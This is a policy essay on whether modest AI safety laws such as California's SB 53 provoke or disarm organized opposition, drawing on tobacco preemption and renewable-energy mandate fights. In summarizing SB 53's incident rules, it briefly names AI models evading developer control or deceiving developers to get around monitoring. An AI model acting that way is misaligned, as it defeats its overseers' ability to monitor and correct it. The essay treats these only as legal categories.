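# Do modest early AI safety rules provoke organized opposition or disarm it?

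## Modest wins, and what counts as opposition to them

Since 2023, governments have adopted a few rules for the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most are disclosure rules, under which a company has to publish its plan for keeping its systems from contributing to a disaster, describe how it tested them, and notify an official when something goes badly wrong. AI safety advocates, who worry about risks ranging from AI-assisted biological weapons to systems that escape human control, pushed for the rules, and in California they had first asked for much more. Opponents of AI regulation organized during the same years, and observers disagree about whether the early rules influenced that opposition.

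If a state legislature passes a disclosure law that covers half a dozen companies, will the opponents of AI regulation be stronger or weaker two years later than if the bill had failed? On the *lightning-rod view*, they will be stronger because any enacted rule gives them a target to organize against. On the *inoculation view*, they will be weaker because a narrow early rule makes oversight normal and leaves them little to attack. On the *stakes view*, the law hardly matters because opposition grows with the money and power at stake and would come either way.

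It is hard to tell whether a modest rule provoked or disarmed opposition, mainly because we can't observe what would have happened if the bill had failed. The record is also short. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the clearest American example, on September 29, 2025, so by December 2026 there were only about fourteen months of history to examine.

### Terms

A *modest win* is an adopted rule or commitment that mainly requires disclosure or reporting and does not stop a company from building or releasing a model. A win can be modest however hard the fight for it was. Modest wins that are statutes are usually *transparency laws*, which require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but do not prescribe how they build their models.

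*Policy feedback* is the effect of an adopted policy on later politics, which can strengthen or undermine the policy. In *Countermobilization*, a study of backlash in American policymaking, Patashnik (2023) observes that the most successful policies build coalitions that support them, while others provoke opposition by imposing losses, overreaching, or challenging arrangements people are strongly attached to. A reporting duty on a few rich companies imposes small losses, but it may still disturb an arrangement those companies value, in which no state supervises the training of AI models.

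*Counter-mobilization* is organized action by opponents to repeal, override, weaken or prevent rules, through lobbying, lawsuits, new legislation or election spending. In the United States, much election spending goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A chief executive who funds a campaign to repeal a regulation is counter-mobilizing, but one who only complains about it in an interview is not.

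Opposition to a bill differs from opposition that an enacted law provokes. Almost any bill that would cost somebody money meets resistance before it passes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), which California legislators had before them in September 2025, lists two business groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless the bill was amended. SB 53 had not yet become law, so that opposition cannot be an effect of its enactment. Better evidence that a law provokes opposition would be attempts to undo it after it is signed, such as a lawsuit against it or a federal statute that displaces it.

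Some cases fall between the two. Utah's HB 286 used the thresholds in California's SB 53 and would have required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Utah had no law to react against, so this looks like ordinary opposition to a bill. But the bill closely resembled a law already in force in nearby California, and the letter could have been an attempt to stop that law from spreading. The test is whether officials would have sent the same letter if Newsom had vetoed SB 53. They probably would have. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the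 Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recounts that the administration's AI Action Plan had already proposed limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules in July 2025, two months before California had its law.

Two more things complicate any count. First, CSIS compared six state bills with European and voluntary frameworks and found that the most demanding proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Modest laws therefore exist partly because opponents could accept them, and quiet after enactment may reflect a bargain struck beforehand. Second, safety bills are a small share of AI legislation. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the states in 2025, of which about a dozen concerned AI safety and 320 concerned deepfakes. A trade group that spends money against "state AI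 laws" may therefore be targeting bills that don't concern safety.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model (a general model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

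The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

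A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". It must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

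The act leaves the content of these answers to the company, but the company must "comply with" its own framework, so breaking it is a violation. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some level of danger, that promise is enforceable, at least until the company rewrites the document and publishes its reasons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supported the bill, cited as a merit of the law that labs can no longer quietly abandon practices they adopted voluntarily. It also kept its older voluntary policy as a separate document, which may go further than the one it published for compliance. A firm can thus keep its more ambitious promises in a document the act does not cover.

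Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify the redactions. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

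Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office must give the legislature and governor an anonymized summary each year, beginning in January 2027, so the public had no official account of what companies had reported during the law's first year.

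The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. MultiState and the Future of Privacy Forum, in its *California's SB 53*, describe the protection as covering contractors, but the enacted text does not cover them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists contractors among the late deletions from the bill.

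Civil penalties run up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue line. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and only large frontier developers are liable, so a smaller company above the computing threshold faces no fine for breaking its reporting duties. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue separately. No provision lets the state block the training or release of a model, which was one of the fears about SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

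SB 53 fits the definition of a modest win, but its drafters expected further legislation. In its findings, the legislature notes that additional legislation may become necessary for smaller developers, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy and argues that further policy should follow. Opponents who fear the next law more than SB 53 can therefore cite its text to support their concern.

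### Whether the law binds anyone

The Brookings explainer *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that no current foundation model meets SB 53's 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If so, SB 53 would have bound nobody when it took effect, and any opposition to it could only have been about precedent.

Published estimates contradict this. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power goes into AI models, puts Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, a figure it rates high-precision. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the bill, as the first model in its data above the threshold. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10^26.

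Other models are closer to the threshold. Epoch estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels the figure speculative and gives a range that extends to both sides of the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, is below it by less than a factor of two. Even GPT-4, from 2023, is at about a fifth of the threshold, so "several orders of magnitude" was wrong even for a model released two years before the law. Epoch's median projection was that around 30 models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027.

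Brookings also counts five to eight companies under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That count is hard to reconcile with Brookings's claim about models, since a company with no model above the threshold falls under the act only if it has started to train one. The law imposed duties on companies from the day it took effect, January 1, 2026, and Anthropic had published a compliance framework before then.

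### Europe and the voluntary commitments

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates a wide range of AI uses. One part covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can be used for many tasks, such as large language models. The Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and a code of practice sets out how their developers can meet the extra duties. The Act as a whole is not a modest win, but its general-purpose part comes closer to being one.

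The voluntary commitments are promises that no statute required, and no regulator can fine a company for breaking them. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four joined later. Twelve had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

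### How one rule overrides another

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject altogether. If a statute's text is unclear, courts decide what it displaces. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It is weaker than a statute because the next president can revoke it, and it cannot void a state law unless it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution gave the president.

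An executive order can still make it expensive for states to keep their AI laws. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework for legislation, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the three is a statute. Such pressure can work anyway, as when Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

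The effect of a federal statute on state AI rules depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. If a federal law required incident reports within 30 days, setting that deadline as a ceiling would void California's 15-day deadline, while setting it as a floor would override only laxer state rules. The moratorium that the US Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 was harsher than an ordinary ceiling because it would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, whether or not Congress put anything in their place.

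The FRONTIER Act, a pending bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, shows how much the drafting matters. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. That would put a ceiling on state rules in most of the areas SB 53 covers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On November 19, Trahan published a summary of the bill that called for a floor instead.

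SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers meet the act's incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule at least as strict, an arrangement that Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, calls "cooperative AI federalism". This option does not cover the published frameworks. The act also voids any California city or county rule adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

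A company that asks for a federal law is therefore not necessarily counter-mobilizing. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 and wants Congress to enact similar transparency requirements nationwide. Campaigning for a federal ceiling that would void SB 53 and put little in its place counts as counter-mobilizing, even if the campaigners call it a national standard.

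## The case that any enacted rule becomes a target

Someone who holds the lightning-rod view can accept that a company loses little by publishing a safety plan and still think that signing SB 53 helped the people who want no AI regulation at all. On this view, enacting the bill changes what those people can do and what they have reason to fear.

### What a law gives its opponents

Before any state has acted, opponents of AI regulation have little to organize against. A lobbyist who kills one bill in Utah has done nothing about the next one in Illinois. A signed law has a specific text and an effective date, so opponents can sue over it, write a federal bill to void it, or put it in a fundraising letter. Political parties have their own reasons to join in. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, cites the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul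 Pierson, who think partisan opponents gain by making each new initiative "a focal point for countermobilization".

According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, SB 53 was a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, and the drafters of an executive order on state AI laws singled it out as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". But opponents also organized against SB 1047, which never became law. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against it, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom to ask for a veto. So showing that opponents attack enacted laws is not enough to make the case. Its proponents also need to explain why passing even a mild law would leave opponents better organized than a defeated bill would.

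Patashnik defines a policy backlash as widely noticed resistance, whether from voters, protesters or organized elites, to a change or attempted change in the policy status quo. He argues in his book that for a backlash to be sustained, people need a motive, the means and an opportunity. The motive is usually that a policy shifts costs or benefits against them, and the means include money and organization. The American system offers many opportunities, since a group that loses in one venue can try a friendlier one. The book's cases of backlash include health care, gun control and school segregation, but it also covers policies that provoked none, such as the savings and loan bailout. Because the theory allows for both outcomes, it is more useful here than the claim that every rule provokes a reaction.

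To show that backlash has become more common, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash." In the 1960s they were mostly about civil rights. By the 2010s they covered health, trade, immigration and much else, and 2016, 2017 and 2019 were among the five years with the most articles. This is a rough measure, since it also reflects journalists' growing fondness for the word. Patashnik attributes the rise in backlash to polarization, cultural change and the growth of government. Conservatives made no attempt to repeal Medicare after Congress created it in the 1960s, but they fought the Affordable Care Act for ten years after it passed. Repeal is still difficult, he adds, but losers now have more reason to keep fighting.

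SB 53 is a disclosure law, and its costs are small, though concentrated on a handful of companies. Lawfare points out that the law formalizes what Anthropic and a few others already did voluntarily, while compelling disclosure from developers that had not followed the best practice. It cites xAI as a company with a record of opaque safety testing. The loss is therefore near zero for Anthropic and noticeable for xAI, but even xAI only has to pay people to write documents and then keep to them.

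The law that passed is hard to attack as overreach. The California Assembly analysis lists late cuts to the bill, including a drop in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law didn't offend voters either. They tell pollsters that they favor safety rules, though few treat them as a priority. That leaves the threat to existing arrangements, which seems to be the strongest trigger for opposition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who worked on the bill, told The New Republic that no American jurisdiction had previously declared catastrophic risk from the most advanced models worth taking seriously. Calvin sees that as an achievement, but an opponent could see it as the reason to get rid of the law.

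Polarization also makes an enacted rule more likely to become a target, as when a California Democrat's bill faces a Republican administration. But the parties had not split cleanly on AI rules in 2025. Republican-led Texas and West Virginia passed AI laws that year, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws.

Mallory SoRelle, a political scientist at Duke University who reviewed Patashnik's book, doubts that interest groups protecting their money should count as a backlash. She would keep the word for reactions to a loss of status and call the rest ordinary politics. Her objection matters for SB 53 because the cost of reporting could by itself explain why a company lobbies against a reporting duty. The lightning-rod theory is needed only if companies fight harder than that cost would justify. The best explanation then would be that they are concerned about what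 might come after the law.

### Why mildness may not help

As the legislature prepared to vote on SB 53, Reed Albergotti (2025) described that reaction in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, an opinion column for the news site Semafor. He called the bill more modest than the one Newsom had vetoed, but wrote that AI companies still opposed it as the first step down a slippery slope. He had heard that the White House saw it as another reason to push for a federal block on state AI regulation. OpenAI had warned lawmakers that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970. The act looked like a simple requirement that development not harm the environment, but Albergotti wrote that it led to long legal battles that hobbled building in the state.

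Under the first-step argument, a company should value defeating a mild law at *c* + *pD*, where *c* is the cost of complying with it, *D* is the cost of the strict law the company fears, and *p* is the amount by which passing the mild law raises the chance of the strict one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs $5 million, the strict law would cost $5 billion, and the mild law makes the strict one 2 percentage points more likely. The company then stands to lose $105 million, of which $100 million comes from the higher chance of the strict law. If the sponsor halves the compliance cost, the expected loss falls by only $2.5 million. Concessions therefore hardly reduce the company's reason to oppose the bill, and if they are what gets it passed, they leave the company worse off.

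The argument depends on *p*. If a modest law relieves pressure on legislators by letting them say they have dealt with the problem, then *p* is negative, and a company that fears strict rules should welcome mild ones. The lightning-rod and inoculation views disagree largely about whether *p* is positive or negative, or at least about which opponents believe it to be.

CEQA is weaker evidence for a positive *p* than OpenAI suggested. Much of its burden comes from lawsuits that neighbors, unions and other private parties can bring to hold up a project, and SB 53 gives outsiders no such right. But a law can also grow through amendment, and the companies have a better case on that point, given the legislature's findings about further legislation.

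Albergotti's account is also weaker evidence than it first appears. He published it on September 10, 2025, before the bill had passed, so it describes opposition to a proposal. He relies on an unnamed source for the White House's view, and the phrase "another reason" implies that officials already wanted the federal block. Companies that merely dislike a bill also have an incentive to make slippery-slope arguments, because complaints about compliance costs persuade few people. The column is good evidence that opponents used the first-step argument, but not that they acted on it. A company that believed *p* was large would fight a mild bill nearly as hard as a strict one, and Anthropic, which faced the same risk of stricter rules as its competitors, endorsed this one.

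### Blame by association

An enacted law can make targets of the people who asked for it, as well as becoming one itself. Anton Leicht, who is sympathetic to AI safety, makes this case in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* and warns the movement against taking what he calls "politically poisoned wins".

Leicht thinks the early wins came easily because politicians in 2023 knew that they did not understand AI, and experts who worried about safety were among the few who could explain it. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met several of these experts, and an AI safety institute and an international summit followed. Leicht thinks this opportunity has passed because politicians now know more about AI, or believe they do, and see safety experts as another lobby.

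He then argues that the lobby has a reputation. American conservatives associate AI safety with Biden-era tech regulation, and an aide can find out with one search which side an expert took on SB 1047. The people behind a bill can also face legal demands. The New Republic reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin for all his documents concerning SB 53.

The next premise is that the movement has little power to make up for its bad reputation. Leicht considers three possible sources of power. Voters approve of safety rules in polls but do not rank the issue among their priorities. Democrats have not adopted it as a cause, so the movement is close enough to the party to suffer retaliation but too distant to benefit from its victories. The quiet bipartisan dealmaking that some commentators call "Secret Congress" works only for policies that cost little money and cause little political embarrassment,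 and he thinks many safety demands don't qualify.

From this he concludes that the movement has to change its agenda and not just its vocabulary, giving up some of its 2023 demands so that Republicans can believe in the change. He thinks pursuing quick wins would get in the way. These include defending whatever safety-influenced agreements remain, supporting broad state AI bills or another fight on the scale of SB 1047, and joining coalitions of convenience with groups such as environmentalists who oppose data centers. Each would tie the movement to other people's unpopular provisions. When a large state law drives three start-ups away, opponents will blame the safety movement and cite the news coverage at the next hearing.

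His last premise is that the reward is too small to justify the risk. He doubts that a Texas law would do much to shape the most consequential AI systems, and he thinks even the most comprehensive rules in secondary jurisdictions would mostly change the optics of later debates. He concludes that advocates should save their political capital and might even publicly distance themselves from laws that people associate with them.

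Leicht published the essay on February 17, 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and its argument only partly applies to that law. His examples are sprawling bills with provisions that nobody in the safety movement would have written, and SB 53 has few such provisions. The "Secret Congress" premise is even a reason to prefer a bill like SB 53, which is modest enough to avoid a partisan fight. The claim about rewards also looks weaker in California than in Texas, because several companies that train frontier models have their headquarters in California.

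A harder problem with the argument is that opponents can blame the safety movement for Colorado's broad 2024 law whether or not the movement supported it. If blame works that way, staying out of state politics gives up the movement's wins and provides little protection. Leicht partly anticipates this when he suggests open distancing, but he gives no example of a movement that escaped blame that way. He also concedes that unless an issue is extraordinarily politicized, it is very difficult to roll back as much as one can pass, which helps the other side.

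### Renewable-energy mandates

Fighting a law takes lawyers, donors, lobbyists who know the committee chairs, and model bills to hand out, and most of the expense comes at the start. Once the fight is over, the staff still need work and the donors still want results, so the organization looks for another fight. The business groups that mobilized after the regulatory wave of the 1970s did this. If SB 53 led opponents to build such an organization, the opposition would continue after the dispute over SB 53 ended.

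State renewable-energy mandates show how an enacted rule can become a target. These laws, which most American states adopted, require electric utilities to get a rising share of their power from sources such as wind and sun by a set date. Texas passed one in 1999, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays*. Leah Stokes's doctoral dissertation, *Power politics* (2015), examines why some states later expanded their mandates while others weakened them. She traced six cases of policy change through archives and more than 100 interviews with politicians, regulators, utilities and interest groups. She found that the balance of power between interest groups explained the outcomes better than the usual explanations, which were changes in party control, in public opinion and in what officials had learned. Rollback was more likely to succeed where opponents were more numerous, more profitable or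 better connected.

Stokes's 2020 book, *Short Circuiting Policy*, helps explain when opposition forms. When a legislature passes a law, hardly anyone knows what it will do, a condition she calls the "fog of enactment". Interest groups learn what is at stake as officials implement the law. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, electric utilities and conservative groups organized across state lines once the early states had shown them the effects. Utilities and fossil fuel companies then lobbied, resisted implementation, went to court, backed primary challengers and paid for campaigns that posed as grassroots movements. Stokes (2021), in *Short Circuiting Policy Book Talk*, stresses that renewable energy had enjoyed support from both parties until interest groups eroded Republican support. That may be the most worrying part for AI, where party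 lines are not yet firm.

Ohio adopted its renewable energy mandate in 2008. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and private companies, drafted model legislation to repeal such laws and played a key role in the push against Ohio's, according to the environmental law group Earthjustice's *Coming Clean in Ohio*. In June 2014 Governor John Kasich signed a two-year freeze of the mandate. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Renewable Energy Companies Use New Clout in Statehouses* (2014) quotes an ALEC official who hoped that Ohio had laid the groundwork for other states to follow. Although Columbia's Earth Institute (2020) calls Ohio's standards "already modest," utilities later helped bring about their repeal, along with a bailout for coal companies. Prosecutors indicted the speaker of the Ohio House for bribery in connection with the effort.

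Kansas's mandate required each utility to have renewable capacity equal to 20 percent of its peak demand by 2020. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The War Against Renewables* reports that a state legislator, Scott Schwab, blamed the attempts to weaken it on Koch Industries, an energy conglomerate, and claimed that the Kansas Chamber of Commerce had declined to endorse him because he defended the mandate. Opponents failed year after year, and Stokes's dissertation still counts Kansas among the states that had fended off rollback. Then in May 2015 the legislature replaced the mandate with a voluntary goal, effective January 1, 2016 (Kansas Legislature, 2015), and Stokes now lists Kansas as a rollback. A law that survives years of opposition can still be rolled back. Ohio froze its mandate six years after enacting it. If the campaign against SB 53 took as long, it would succeed in 2031.

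The comparison with AI rules is limited, mainly because of money. A renewable mandate shifts sales from coal and gas plants to other producers, while SB 53 takes no customers from anyone. Mandates also create defenders, since wind and solar companies grow under them and hire lobbyists. Few people make a living from SB 53, except perhaps some outside evaluators and compliance lawyers. A mandate can also achieve its goal before opponents repeal it. According to the Energy and Policy Institute's *Kansas Renewable Energy Policies Attacked*, Kansas utilities had passed the 20 percent target five years early. The repeal therefore removed a requirement they had already met, and the turbines stayed up. By contrast, if Congress voids a disclosure law, companies can simply stop disclosing.

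Stokes's evidence also bears more directly on who wins a repeal fight than on whether the law caused it. She studied states with policies to defend or expand, and her main variable is the strength of the competing interests, which fits the stakes view at least as well as the lightning-rod view. The cross-state organizing that followed the early laws does favor the lightning-rod view, and that organizing has continued. Legal Planet's *Renewable Energy Policy After the Federal Retreat* (2026) still lists Ohio, Iowa, Missouri and about a dozen other states as weakening their support for renewables.

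### Local smoking rules and the override from above

When advocates win rules one jurisdiction at a time, a higher government can void them all with a single vote. The tobacco industry built a strategy on this. From the mid-1980s, a growing number of American towns and counties restricted smoking and tobacco sales to minors. In *Preemption in tobacco control*, Siegel, Carol and Jordan (1997) counted about 1,006 communities with a tobacco ordinance by the end of 1995. They searched a database of local ordinances, state laws and preemption bills from the 1996 session, and several readers independently coded the contents. They concluded that the industry had responded to the ordinances by advancing legislation in 29 states to take away local authority over tobacco.

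The industry did not always ask for preemption openly. Its allies added it to genuine tobacco-control bills, so health groups ended up supporting bills that limited what every city in the state could do. They attached it to bills that states had to pass to meet a federal requirement on sales to minors. They also promoted "superpreemption" bills, which would have ended all local control of tobacco policy. Legislators introduced 26 bills containing preemption in 1996 and enacted only two, but each applied to a whole state.

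Tobacco industry insiders were unusually frank about why the industry wanted preemption. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017) quotes Victor Crawford, a former industry lobbyist, as saying, "We could never win at the local level." He explained that the first priority was to move the subject to the federal level or, failing that, to the states. Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote in a 1994 internal document that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states". An advocacy group chose these quotations, but both come from insiders, and Walls was not writing for the public.

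The timing of state tobacco preemption supports the view that any enacted rule becomes a target better than anything in the energy case. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that the tobacco industry and its allies often introduced bills to preempt local rules shortly after the first community in a state had adopted or considered a smoke-free ordinance. Many of the resulting laws also set a weak statewide standard full of exemptions, or a "low ceiling" in the terms of the AI debate.

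Mowery and colleagues also tried to measure the damage. At the end of 2001, 18 states preempted local smoking rules in at least one major setting. Those states had 34.8 local ordinances on average, compared with 80.8 elsewhere, but the numbers varied so much from state to state that the difference was not statistically significant. In preempted states, 69.1 percent of indoor workers had a smoke-free workplace, compared with 72.4 percent elsewhere. The clearest gap was in smokers' attitudes. In preempted states, 35.6 percent of smokers favored smoking bans in most indoor places, compared with 44.1 percent elsewhere, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for cigarette taxes, region and other factors. The data all come from a single point in time, so they can't rule out that states already friendlier to smoking were the ones that preempted.

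In a later study covering a longer period, *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025), Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues examined local laws from 1999 to 2021. They found less local activity under preemption, though some communities still found ways to act. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws while state preemption was in force, and 27 did so after its repeal.

The smoking rules eventually spread anyway. Delaware repealed its preemption in 2002, and eight other states had followed, at least in part, by the time Mowery and colleagues wrote. No state had a comprehensive smoke-free law in effect in 2000. *Stuck in Neutral* shows that 27 did by 2014, counting the District of Columbia, but no state had passed one since 2012 and 24 still had none. The industry's use of preemption therefore delayed the rules by a decade or two in many places and longer in some,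 which is worth a great deal of money to a cigarette company. Winning after a similar delay would be little comfort to AI safety advocates, many of whom think dangerous systems could arrive within a few years.

They might not win on it either, because the direct experience that rescued smoking rules has no obvious counterpart in AI. People spent time in smoke-free restaurants and offices, and studies that Mowery and colleagues cite found that support rose after the laws took effect, especially among smokers. Few Californians will ever read a frontier AI framework, and they won't notice one in daily life. But AI companies have less reason to fight than cigarette makers did in one respect, since the tobacco industry's internal documents show that it expected smoke-free rules to reduce sales.

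Tobacco companies also had to win state by state, whereas one act of Congress could void every state AI law, so a win for opponents of AI rules would achieve more but be harder to get. After the Senate defeated the moratorium, Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to look for other places to put it. In The New Republic, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, compared the effort to *Night of the Living Dead* because "it keeps coming back".

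In the tobacco fights, a preemption bill typically followed the first local ordinance in the state. The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws came before any state had a law on frontier AI safety. The Senate rejected it almost three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The moratorium's supporters could point to Colorado's broad 2024 law and to hundreds of pending bills.

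## The case that narrow transparency laws disarm opponents

Scott Wiener proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, before the more modest SB 53. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, he described SB 1047 as a liability law, under which a developer that skipped safety testing would have had legal exposure if something went wrong (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 became a transparency law.

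People who hold the inoculation view expect a narrow transparency law to cost companies too little to be worth a long fight. They also expect it to make the next law easier to pass by changing what companies want, what officials are used to, and how far legislators trust lobbyists. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

### Writing down what companies already do

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group that, by Wiener's account, included two opponents of the bill and one person more sympathetic to it. While the group worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of the old bill, the whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), came out in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in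 which companies publish information about their systems and outsiders can check it, but did not endorse any bill. Wiener then added the publication and reporting duties to SB 53.

Legislators softened the bill again before the final vote. According to the California Assembly analysis, the late changes included exempting false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and removing risk assessments for internally used models from public disclosure.

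The resulting bill was close to what the leading companies were already doing. Anthropic (2025) said so when it endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted practices similar to its own. In *What They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill codified the companies' voluntary commitments and stressed that it created no new liability for harms caused by AI. A company that had promised to publish a safety plan would look bad if it then fought a law requiring one. That embarrassment may not always prevent opposition, though. Wiener recalled that the heads of the major labs had promised in Washington and Seoul to do safety testing, then hated the idea of making the promise law.

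SB 53's narrowness won over some people who dislike regulation. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation praised the law on libertarian grounds for relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical mandates or approval before release, and for deferring to existing national and international standards. It called SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047. Companies that opposed SB 53 had also called it a first step, as a warning.

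Even a pure disclosure law can end up in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, though the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision lets it require commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. As a San Francisco supervisor, Wiener wrote an ordinance requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, and the city had to repeal it because it was losing in court. He later wrote a state law that makes large corporations disclose their carbon emissions, which the Chamber of Commerce attacked as compelled speech. Wiener said in October 2025 that the courts had rejected that argument. The carbon law covers far more companies than SB 53 does, which partly explains why a national business lobby challenged it in court.

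Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and co-host of the podcast, suggested that SB 53 is on safer ground because companies mostly have to report what they have already done. Wiener agreed that a company with no safety policy could say so and accept the public embarrassment. The enacted text is stricter and requires large frontier developers to write a framework and comply with it.

### Dividing the industry

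Publishing a safety plan costs a lab little, but following it may be expensive. A lab that spends weeks testing a model before release can lose customers to a rival that does not. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for wanting a law, saying that without one, labs could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

This adds a term to the first-step argument, in which defeating a mild law is worth *c* + *pD*, the cost of complying plus the expected cost of stricter rules. If a company gains *g* from its rivals having to comply too, defeating the law is worth *c* + *pD* − *g*. In the earlier invented example, *pD* was $100 million. A company that already complies has a *c* near zero, so it should support the law if its *g* is more than $100 million. A company that has done little on safety has a larger *c*, and its *g* is zero or negative because the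 law removes its advantage, so it has reason to oppose the same law.

Dividing opponents is familiar advice in political science. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, lists eight strategies for advocates whose policies benefit scattered and poorly organized people, as AI safety rules do. They include fragmenting the interests of opposing groups, considering the risk of backlash while designing a policy, and coopting partisan opponents. He also advises making a program more redistributive only after it is established, which is the closest item on his list to starting with disclosure and tightening later. Patashnik thinks these strategies can improve the odds of limiting backlash, but he does not expect them to fully neutralize opponents in a polarized country.

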